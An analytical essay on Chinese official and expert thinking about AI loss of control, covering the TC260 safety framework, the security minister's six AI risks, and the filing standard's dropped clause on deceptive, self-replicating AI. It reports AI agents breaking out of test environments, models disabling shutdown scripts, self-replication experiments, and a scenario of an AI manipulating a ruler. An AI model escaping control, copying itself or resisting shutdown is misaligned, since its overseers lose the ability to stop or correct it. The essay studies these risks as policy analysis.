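Nobody outside the process knows who drafted the individual sentences, but the cybersecurity bureaucracy was in charge and brought in much of China's AI establishment to help. The CAC guided the work and TC260 organised it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the other bodies involved. OhmyNews reports that 26 organisations took part. The acknowledgments for version 2.0 included government-linked technical bodies, universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

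Most of the evidence suggests that the bureaucracy got the idea from scientists, who were discussing it earlier. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, who later headed the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, wrote about machines that could improve themselves and surpass the human brain. He also co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks), apparently the same paper as Wen Gao's. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the paper as rambling and in places confused, but two of its themes, self-improvement and the "uncontrollability of consciousness", reappear in the Framework. The second may explain why the drafters of 1.0 included self-awareness in their scenario. Both ideas are also common in Western writing and science fiction, so they may not have come from this paper.

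Xue Lan, the technology policy scholar who chaired the science ministry committee that produced the 2021 norms, later co-wrote a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. His co-authors on the October 2023 paper included Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They called on large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

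Sheehan sees that year as the turning point. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and the Beijing Academy devoted a full day to it in June. Yao and three other Chinese scientists then attended the first of a series of international dialogues on AI safety. When the group met in Beijing in March 2024, it recommended "red lines" that developers of advanced AI should not cross. The signatories included the head of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company.

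These scientists didn't all agree about the danger or what to do:

- Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later argued for building stronger shields rather than blunting the spear.
- Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. His laboratory does some of the best safety research in China.
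- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to control, and he was more concerned about fraud with deepfakes than about superintelligence. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.
- Gao described artificial general intelligence in 2024 as a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

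Some people in industry are even less worried. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that American companies talk about, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

Scientists have unusually good access to the leadership. Gao taught the Politburo's study session on AI in 2018, and Xi wrote to congratulate Yao on twenty years of work in China. Scholars dominate the government's advisory committees, and Chinese business leaders have less say in policy than their American counterparts. But Sheehan told Colville that "we don't really know" how well the top leaders understand AI, and he called the evidence that Yao's warnings reach them circumstantial.

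The Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, has at least given scientists space. In January 2026 it published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue on superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety. In 2023, Zeng had warned the UN Security Council of the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reported that he repeated the warning at a forum in Beijing in July 2026 and said that people must not forget their responsibility to control AI.

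Security officials joined the discussion later, at least in public. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Two weeks later, the minister of state security published a long article on AI, but he was mainly concerned with political control and foreign enemies, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. Security agencies may have given secret advice much earlier, but on the public record, scientists raised the danger, diplomats and the leadership made guarding against it a principle, and cybersecurity officials wrote it into technical guidance.

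China's official documents used the term "loss of control" without an agreed meaning. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, reported that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. The general Chinese word, *shikong*, can mean that a machine malfunctions or that people can no longer manage it. A factory robot with a broken sensor would fit only the first meaning, because its operators could still cut the power.

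### Legal force and audience

None of these texts makes it illegal to release an AI system that cannot be stopped.

| Text | Legal force | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | Soft law from one ministry's advisers | Domestic |
| UN statement, July 2023 | None | Foreign |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | None; a statement of principles | Foreign |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | An instruction to officials, not a rule for companies | Domestic |
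| The Framework, 2024–2026 | Non-binding guidance for later standards | Disputed |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | None, but officials draft with it in mind | Both |

The Framework is harder to interpret because TC260 may have written it mainly for foreigners, in which case the passages about runaway AI may be diplomacy. TC260 said it wrote version 1.0 to implement Xi's global initiative and promote consensus among governments, and it has published an English translation of each version. China Daily, the government's English-language newspaper, quoted an expert who said 2.0 aligned China more closely with international norms.

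Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The committee released version 2.0 during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later.

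This is convincing for the Framework as a whole, but less so for the passages on loss of control. The standards that Sheehan and Singer list as finished dealt with labels for AI-generated content. The Framework could guide Chinese engineers on labelling and still include a paragraph about AI competing with humanity mostly to reassure foreigners.

The release of 3.0 gives some support to that suspicion. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman mentioned it to reporters the day after it came out, while calling for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". In a state television report for Chinese audiences, republished as CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), officials and experts discussed contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source software and the duties of companies, but none of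 them mentioned AI escaping human control.

One news report is weak evidence, but China may provide stronger evidence. It has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India. If the standard requires companies to show that they can stop an agent, it will be hard to dismiss the Framework's warnings as mere diplomacy.

Beijing's reaction to warnings about AI also depends on who gives them. On the day TC260 released 3.0, the same spokesman condemned "fearmongering" over AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that China Daily described American AI executives' calls for a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Beijing could believe both that AI is dangerous and that its rivals are exploiting the danger. But the Chinese texts call for safeguards while development continues, and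 none calls for China to slow down.

The Party's theoretical press is better evidence of domestic concern, because its readers are mostly officials. Its writers had not settled on a view in 2026. In June, a periodical on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published an essay by Yang Jianlei as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). Yang called AI a tool without a consciousness of its own and warned that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement.

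Six weeks later, after the Hugging Face incident, the same website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which treated loss of control as a real risk. Zhong partly blamed America's market-led approach. He also argued that an AI may act unsafely even if everything it says is safe, which could have been useful to China's chatbot regulators.

In November, *Qiushi* itself went further, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

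## Does fear for the Party's rule produce fear of uncontrolled AI?

*Qiushi*'s warning about an "intelligence explosion" concerned a danger to human survival. Fear for the Party's rule carries over to AI only if officials worry about uncontrolled AI because it could end that rule. There are good reasons why Chinese leaders should think this way, and good reasons why they might not. So far, the public statements of the people who guard the regime better fit the reasons they might not.

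### The case for carry-over

The argument has four steps:

1. The Party does not accept any organised power in China that it cannot discipline. Private companies may grow large, but the Party can summon their owners.
2. An AI system that nobody can correct or stop, and that has obtained money, computers or access to important networks, would be a power of this kind. It would not need any wish to rule.
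3. If no human can control the system, the Party can't control it either.
4. Leaders who put the Party's survival first will therefore worry about loss of control more than they would if they were thinking only of accidents.

Sheehan and Singer make the third step. They see several fears behind version 2.0 of the Framework, including that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. This is hard to dispute, since the Party consists of humans. But the two analysts added the reference to the Party themselves, and Chinese officials usually mention only human control. When Xi called in July 2026 for AI to stay under human control, the state news agency Xinhua explained his meaning at length in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). It wrote that China wanted to prevent runaway AI from harming human welfare, and did not mention any danger to the Party's rule.

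The third step also doesn't hold in reverse, because an AI can be outside the Party's control while an American company or a foreign army controls it. Someone whose concern is the Party's survival has reason to fear both uncontrolled AI and foreign-controlled AI, and the second already exists. They could accept the first three steps and still work only on foreign models and hackers. The fourth step is therefore the doubtful one, because it assumes that loss of control will stand out among the many ways AI could hurt the Party.

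In *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gives autocrats a further reason to worry about AI. An AI that tried to take over a democracy would have to get past a legislature, courts, regional governments and the press. In a dictatorship, it might only have to manipulate one suspicious man. Harari draws on the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard. In Harari's modern version, a security algorithm wakes the ruler at night, tells him that the defence minister is about to kill him and asks for permission to strike first. The ruler becomes the algorithm's puppet if he trusts it, but may be killed before morning if he doesn't.

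Harari's argument is about what dictators should fear, and it doesn't show that any of them do. It also fits China imperfectly. Xi has concentrated power, but he presumably still hears from rival ministries, the army and the Party's own departments, so an AI would have to deceive more than one of them. Centralised rule might even help in an emergency, because a government that faces no independent courts can order data centres to shut down at once. Still, Harari's argument adds a possibility missing from the four steps, that an AI could take over by working for the ruler rather than by challenging the Party from outside.

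Elon Musk says he has made a version of this argument to Chinese officials. In a July 2023 online conversation with two members of the US Congress, he said he had told senior officials during a visit to China some weeks earlier that if they built a superintelligence, it would be in charge of China instead of the Communist Party. He said he thought the point had made an impression on them.

This is only Musk's claim. He has a large car factory in Shanghai, and he was arguing at the time that China would cooperate on AI safety, so he had reasons to describe his hosts as receptive. Officials may also politely agree with a major investor without changing their minds. At most, his story shows that some of them have probably heard the argument.

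### The case against

The simplest objection is that the regime needs AI too much to dwell on its dangers. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software, including products for commercial customers. These findings suggest that the regime's purchases of AI both help it stay in power and help the AI industry grow.

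Self-reliance and growth also give the Party reasons to develop AI faster. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, opened his September 2026 article on AI with the case for doing so. In David Cowhig's translation (2026), Chen wrote that China must treat AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". He was summarising Xi's instructions, which he could not ignore.

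But leaders can fear something they need. Governments that depend on armies also fear coups, and they respond with political commissars, rival units and frequent changes of command. Similarly, a regime that depends on AI could buy a great deal of it and still insist on being able to switch it off. AI's usefulness explains why China doesn't slow its development, but it is weak evidence of what the country's leaders fear.

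Another objection is that AI may look more loyal than the people it replaces. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) models why insecure rulers often choose mediocre deputies. A capable deputy is better at judging whether a plot will succeed, and therefore better at choosing when to betray the ruler. An AI system seems to remove this problem because it is capable but has no family, faction or ambitions of its own, so a ruler who trusts nobody might welcome one.

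If he thinks this way, he will give AI more of the work of watching his subordinates, which is how Harari's dictator gets into trouble. His fear for the regime would then increase the risk of losing control of AI while making him less worried about it, which is nearly the opposite of carry-over. This reasoning depends on the ruler believing that AI has no aims of its own. Reports of models disabling shutdown scripts, like those in version 3.0 of the Framework, might change his mind.

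Security services may also be poorly prepared to notice an uncontrolled AI. Their officers look for spies, dissidents and foreign governments, which all have motives and contacts to investigate. An AI agent that copies itself because copying helps it finish a task has no sponsor for them to find. Officers with this training would ask who had sent it, which is usually the right question because most cyberattacks do have somebody behind them. But they might keep looking for a foreign sponsor long after they should have started trying to shut the agent down.

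### Before September 2026

If the objections are right, the security leadership should talk mostly about enemies who use AI, not about runaway AI as a danger to the Party.

An early test is the 30 May 2023 meeting of the Party's Central Commission for National Security, which Xi chaired. According to the official summary, the commission called for safeguarding political security and improving the security governance of internet data and AI. Some foreign reports took this as a sign of alarm about advanced AI. The timing encouraged that reading, since ChatGPT was six months old and Western scientists were warning that AI could cause human extinction. Musk landed in Beijing the same day, so his conversations there are unlikely to have influenced the meeting.

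The summary does mention political security and AI together, and it came from the body in charge of the whole security system. But it doesn't argue that AI threatens political security or describe what AI might do to the Party. The surrounding text is about internet data, and the CAC had released its draft rules for chatbots only seven weeks earlier, so the commission could easily have been thinking of leaks and forbidden content. The meeting shows that the commission was paying attention to AI, but not what its members feared from AI.

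The Ministry of State Security gave more detail that November in an article on the national security challenges of AI. The risks it named included data theft, cyberattacks, economic harm and military change, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In April 2026 Chen described military AI in *Qiushi* as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, as MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported. One would expect an intelligence service to raise these subjects, all of which involve a human rival.

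### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article of 13 September 2026 is a much better test, because imagining threats to the Party is probably more Chen's job than anyone else's in the Chinese government. The article appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

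The central part of the article is a list of six risks, which the financial news site JRJ printed in Chinese in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). They are, in Chen's order:

| Risk area | What Chen describes | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
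| 2. Cyberattack and defence | Faster discovery of software flaws, automated attacks on critical infrastructure | Some countries and organisations |
| 3. Spying and leaks | AI-assisted collection of secrets, sensitive data entered into foreign AI products, insecure AI agents | Foreign intelligence services, careless Chinese users, weak software |
| 4. Unequal technological development | Export controls, control of industry standards, closed-source systems | "Certain countries", which plainly means the United States |
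| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, abuse of personal information, laws that lag behind | No single culprit |
| 6. Warfare | AI that helps armies gather intelligence, make decisions and choose targets | Rival armed forces |

Chen links AI to the regime most directly in the first item, where he writes that hostile use of generative AI "directly" threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security. He adds that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, which suggests that he is thinking of scale. A propagandist who once had to pay writers can now produce rumours in bulk for very little money.

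So concern for the regime does extend to AI, but the concern is about misuse, above all by foreigners. None of the six risks involves an AI acting against the wishes of the people running it.

Three passages come close to expressing fear of uncontrolled AI. In the second item, Chen describes a new stage of cyber conflict in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. He names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of it. Chen attributes the dangerous capability to "some countries and organisations", which use it to find flaws and carry out complex attacks, so people still direct the machines he describes. An engineer might nonetheless read the passage as a warning about systems that act too fast for people to supervise.

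The third item mentions open-source agents such as "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, a program that became enormously popular in the first half of 2026. Chen worries that outsiders could remotely control the permissions it has on a user's device, or that it could leak the user's information. His concern is that the wrong person may control Lobster, rather than that Lobster may slip out of control, although an agent that can use a computer by itself would be a natural example of that risk.

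In the fifth item, Chen comes closest to describing a problem that no enemy causes. He says that when systems make decisions automatically, it is hard to determine who is responsible, and that AI has outgrown existing laws and ethical principles. But responsibility is a different problem from control. A bank can know how to switch off the program that refuses loans and still not know who should compensate a wrongly rejected customer.

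Chen's six risk areas don't mention any AI attacking a target that its developers had not chosen. The omission is striking because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and Chen knew enough about American AI to name two particular models. He presented those models as weapons that other people could use.

The remedies he recommends mostly strengthen the state's control over the whole field. The first is the Party's overall leadership, including the principle that the Party manages the internet and data, according to *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) also lists stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI risks, more research on chips and software, and faster progress on AI laws.

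Some of these measures could help against a runaway system. A monitoring platform might detect an agent spreading through a network, and Chen wants the new laws to cover research and development, which the existing chatbot rules mostly don't. But the same measures would also be useful against spies and rumour-mongers, whom he does mention, so they don't show that he had runaway systems in mind too.

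Bloomberg wrote that Chen saw the risks of AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* (2026), in the US Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, contrasted his remarks with American warnings that AI might escape control or threaten humanity, saying Chen seemed more concerned that foreign powers would use AI to subvert Communist rule.

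Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, went further. He told the New York Times, as World Journal reported, that Beijing was treating AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared human task. He expected it to refuse to compromise political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. Chen's list alone doesn't establish this prediction, particularly as China Daily quotes Chen calling for open international rules. But if Gao is right, fear for the regime could make loss of control harder to prevent, because foreign inspectors in a Chinese AI laboratory would look like spies to the ministry.

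The omission may be innocent. The ministry's job is to catch spies and saboteurs, so Chen may have left technical failures to other agencies. One of those agencies, the CAC, had already discussed AI risks. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported that Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, presented five areas of AI risk on 1 September, the same day she warned about models that attack real systems.

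This division of labour would be sensible, but it wouldn't support the hypothesis. A cybersecurity official would worry about AI escape as a cybersecurity problem, while the minister who guards the regime would worry about enemies. The hypothesis requires the minister to share the official's worry about AI escape, or the official to cite protecting the regime as a reason for it.

Chen may also know more than he publishes, since a ministry that had worked out how a rogue AI could bring down the Party might well keep its analysis secret. His silence therefore doesn't prove that he isn't worried. But the possibility of a secret analysis isn't evidence that fear for the Party's rule carries over to uncontrolled AI, because it is compatible with anything he might say in public.

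### Job losses

Officials do not seem slow to connect new technology with the Party's survival. Their changing attitude to job losses suggests that they made a similar connection there within about two years.

In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes two small surveys of Chinese experts who advise the government and companies on AI. He had roughly a dozen of them rank seven risks over the coming decade. They ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when it was virtually level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, and a dozen people chosen by one researcher can't represent Chinese policymakers. The result is still interesting as a rough sign of what such people talk about, because both of the leading risks could affect public order.

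Several experts separately told Sheehan that events in Wuhan had helped change official thinking. The technology company Baidu was introducing driverless taxis there in 2024. In late June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, although it complained even more about ride-hailing apps. About two weeks later a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument about lost jobs became one of the most popular topics on Chinese social media.

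Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering driverless taxis and cancelling at the last minute. He found no written record of this "strike", and it may be only a rumour. But he thinks a strike would explain why a brief row online had such a large effect, because collective action over economic grievances tends to get the Party's attention.

After that, concern about jobs appeared in one policy document after another:

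- In August 2025 the government's "AI+" plan, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, called for assessments of the risk to employment.
- A few months later, a national standard gave companies some guidance on how to carry out these assessments, although they were not mandatory.
- In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and employment.
- In March 2026 the new Five-Year Plan called for the country to address AI's effect on jobs.

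The Framework had already linked AI to stability in 2024, though vaguely. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage in version 1.0 saying that AI was changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education, and so challenging the "stable performance of traditional social order". Version 2.0 said more plainly that AI was sharply reducing the demand for traditional labour.

Officials worry about the fear of unemployment as well as unemployment itself. Sheehan cites a headline in which the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* said that AI must be controllable and that "technological anxiety must also be controllable". In the second phrase, *kekong* ("controllable") refers to the public mood.

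The comparison shows that officials can turn a side effect of AI into a political problem without any foreign enemy. Baidu is a Chinese company, and nobody needed to blame a foreign power for the anger of Wuhan's taxi drivers. The objection that the regime notices only hostile outsiders is therefore too strong.

Second, job losses threaten the Party because of how people react. Workers who lose their income complain online and may organise, and the Party has decades of experience in watching for this. A runaway AI would have to threaten the regime differently, at least at first. It would not need to anger anyone or gather followers, so the Party's usual warning signs might not reveal it. Censors who can spot anger among taxi drivers have no comparable way to notice that a program has copied itself to another server.

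This suggests how fear for the Party's rule might eventually produce fear of uncontrolled AI. If an uncontrolled agent shut down a city's hospitals or payment system, people would blame the government, and loss of control would immediately become a stability issue. Driverless taxis had that effect on the issue of jobs, but no runaway AI has yet had it on loss of control in China. The best-known incident so far involves American companies, and it gave Chinese commentators an opportunity to criticise the American approach.

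If the Party came to see runaway AI as a threat to its rule, it might add safeguards while still accelerating AI, as officials have done in response to concerns about jobs. They asked companies to assess the effects of AI on employment, promised more training, and publicised an arbitration ruling that companies can't dismiss workers merely because AI can do their jobs. But they did not slow AI down, and the plan that first called for employment risk assessments was itself a plan to spread AI faster.

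### What clearer evidence would look like

The link between human control and Party control is logically sound, and some officials may well accept it in private. But the public record does not show that fear for the Party's rule makes officials fear losing control of AI, and Chen's article is moderate evidence that it does not, even in the ministry where one would most expect it. The article is strong evidence for the narrower claim that fear for the regime makes officials worry about AI in hostile hands.

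A clearer sign would be an official text explaining how an AI system with no hostile person behind it could endanger the Party's governing position. It would be stronger evidence if it came from Chen's ministry or the national security commission, and stronger still if it were written for officials rather than foreign diplomats. The argument would have to depend on the Party's role. General calls for the Party to lead AI policy don't qualify, since Chinese officials call for Party leadership of almost everything.

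The regime's handling of its own AI would be even better evidence. A leadership that feared AI as a rival would be especially careful with systems that select targets, watch officials or filter the information it receives. It might forbid any one model from doing all three, require independent channels of human reporting, or make the security services prove that they can shut their systems down. Such rules might well be secret, but they would be hard to explain as diplomacy, and officials would not need them to regulate chatbots.

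## Does content control crowd out work on loss of control?

Chen's article shows the worries of only one security minister. Engineers and regulators could still work on uncontrolled AI for their own reasons. But if content control has crowded out that work, China would be neglecting loss of control without anyone having decided to.

The most direct accounts of this come from conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese regulators still focus on information security and content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of human control over AI. Leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research subject in its own right.

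There is good evidence that China puts far less effort into loss of control than into content control, but only weak evidence that content control is the reason. China would look much the same if content control had displaced nothing and the country had simply started late on a newer problem. The pursuit of economic growth also explains the gap at least as well as content control does.

### How one concern could displace the other

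The CAC learned to regulate AI by regulating what people read and watch. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how its staff learned from the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes which information to ask companies for and which changes were technically possible. Specialised CAC teams have since audited companies, focusing heavily on how their models answer politically sensitive questions. Because of this history, the CAC knows how to hire more people who can judge an answer about Taiwan, but it may not know how to recruit someone who can tell whether an AI agent is hiding its abilities, or see why it needs such a person.

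But the CAC is one of several agencies involved in AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also lists the ministries for industry, science, state security and public security, among others, and the CAC's workload doesn't stop the industry ministry from testing AI agents. According to the same roadmap, no single institution in the United States is clearly responsible for evaluating models either, and the United States has no filing procedure for chatbots, so a government can fail to build this expertise without censoring anything.

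Within companies, content control and work on loss of control compete for money and skilled staff. Part of the work on content control is easy to estimate. For a text-only chatbot, the filing standard requires people to check at least 5,600 items by hand: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 questions that test refusals. At two minutes each, that would take one person about 190 hours, or less than five weeks of work. Filtering, labelling and monitoring require more resources. Alibaba could presumably afford all this and a team on loss of control as well, while a start-up with three safety engineers might not. In its introduction to the standard, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models.

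The laboratories' attitude to safety matters more than the hours they spend on content control. If China abolished its content rules, a laboratory that does safety work only because the rules demand it would probably do less safety work, and no more on loss of control than before. Content control crowds out other work only if a manager wants to study loss of control but can't because his staff are busy with the question bank. There may be such managers, but the Asia Society's account doesn't describe one.

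Political control could also do damage without taking up anyone's time, by keeping bad news from the people who need it. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They compared AI with nuclear power, noting that the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at Chernobyl, although people had worried about the arms race. A flawed reactor and operators' mistakes caused the accident, and "authoritarian crisis bungling" made it worse. They added that Beijing's hurry to make progress had invited disaster before.

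Secrecy helped cause the Chernobyl disaster and then made it worse. Soviet engineers had found during tests at another plant in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, but nobody made sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood this. Chinese officials have also punished people for giving warnings. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for telling colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer in Hangzhou who sees an AI agent disable its shutdown script might decide it is safer to restart the machine and keep quiet.

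Drexel and Kelley's comparison combines haste with the mishandling of crises, and neither is the same as content control. Haste has more to do with growth and rivalry. The point about secrecy is harder to dismiss, although Chinese institutions publish some unwelcome findings about AI. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that cybersecurity authorities also issued several public warnings about the agent OpenClaw in 2026.

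Still, criticising a whole class of products is much safer than reporting an accident at a company the leadership admires. The best-known case of agents breaking out of a test is American, but that is poor evidence about where breakouts happen, because a Chinese laboratory might not disclose one.

Secrecy also hinders safety research in a more visible way. According to Singer and Sheehan, some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets, and the authorities have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Technical research on the safety of advanced AI is newer in China than in America, as Sheehan observed in 2026, so these researchers lose contact with the people who have worked on the problem longest. The restrictions are meant to protect technology from foreigners and have little to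 do with chatbots' political answers.

### The clause on deception

The filing standard is the closest thing to direct evidence of crowding out, because its drafters included a passage on loss of control and later removed it. CSET has translated four versions of the standard, so the removal can be dated fairly closely.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), released on 29 February, tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also tells them to focus on the danger that someone might use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The earlier draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), released that October, has no such passage.

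Eleven weeks later, TC260 released a draft national standard based on the document, with the passage removed. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 review of Chinese bodies that resemble AI safety institutes, places the passage in an "initial draft", but the translations show that it was added after the first draft and remained in the finished text.

| Version | Date | Status | Passage on long-term risks |
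|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | October 2023 | Draft for comment | No |
| Technical document | February 2024 | Requirements that providers "must follow" | Yes |
| Draft national standard | May 2024 | Draft for comment | No |
| National standard | In force since November 2025 | Recommended, but supports filing | No |

TC260 does not appear to have explained the change. The May draft adds an overview of the key issues that services "currently face" (in CSET's translation), and lists cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A focus on current issues would exclude a long-term risk almost by definition. On the crowding-out reading, the drafters had to choose a purpose for the filing standard and chose content control.

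The rest of the text makes this less convincing, because the revisions removed ideological and industrial requirements along with the passage on deception. The drafters dropped a rule that companies should check users' input so as to guide the model towards "positive" answers, which sounds much like the Party's slogan "positive energy". The final standard also lacks the assessment of chip and software supply chains that was still in the May draft.

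More likely, the drafters wanted requirements an assessor could check. In the final version, nearly every requirement comes with a method of evaluation, an expected result and a rule for deciding whether the company complies. It is hard to see how an assessor would judge whether a company was paying close attention to self-replicating AI. The February document had no test for this either. Its assessment chapter dealt with training data, answers and refusals, so a company could probably have filed its chatbot that spring without doing anything about deception.

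The subject also reappeared only four months after the May draft, when the same committee published version 1.0 of the Framework, with its scenario of AI escaping control. The Framework gave loss of control more space but has less force than the filing standard.

The drafters were also familiar with the problem of loss of control. The final standard lists Pan Xudong and Yang Min among its main drafters and Fudan University among the organisations involved. Fudan researchers with those names co-wrote *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), one of the best-known Chinese experiments on loss of control. They asked AI agents built on two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to make working copies of themselves, and the agents succeeded in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. Because the researchers had asked for the copies, the experiment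 measured the agents' ability to replicate rather than any inclination to escape.

Wang Yingchun is also on the list. A Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher of that name wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the aim of governance had moved from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control. China Daily (2025) reports that he called this a "major leap". If these are the same people, writing content standards did not prevent them from thinking about loss of control. It may have left them less time for it, though, and a country that needs the same few experts for both jobs gets less of each done.

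### Who tests for loss of control?

Safety ratings suggest that Chinese developers do less on safety than the American leaders, but not that content control is the cause. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In its summer 2025 ratings, the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek each got an F, while the American developers Meta and xAI each got a D. In the winter edition, all four were in the D range, as was Alibaba.

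Neither Meta nor xAI has to uphold the core socialist values to release a chatbot at home, so their poor marks must have had another cause. Companies also earn higher ratings for publishing policies and voluntarily disclosing information, which Chinese companies do less often, so an F doesn't prove a company runs no tests.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named five companies, none of them Chinese, that had published and updated fuller safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute considers even these frameworks weak, since some lack numerical thresholds or independent audits. It links the new publications to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. If companies write about dangerous capabilities when the law is about to require it, the simplest explanation of the Chinese pattern is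 that companies there test content because Chinese law requires it.

State-linked institutes do more of the published work on loss of control. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested Chinese and foreign models for risks including strategic deception and self-replication. None of the models crossed the laboratory's "red lines", its thresholds for intolerable risk.

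CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, has a more uneven record. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included items that the newsletter ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates what seems to be the first of these as "appeals for rights", which would have a different meaning. By May 2025, the quarterly update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of the benchmark that includes frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes it as the most comprehensive overhaul of the tests so far.

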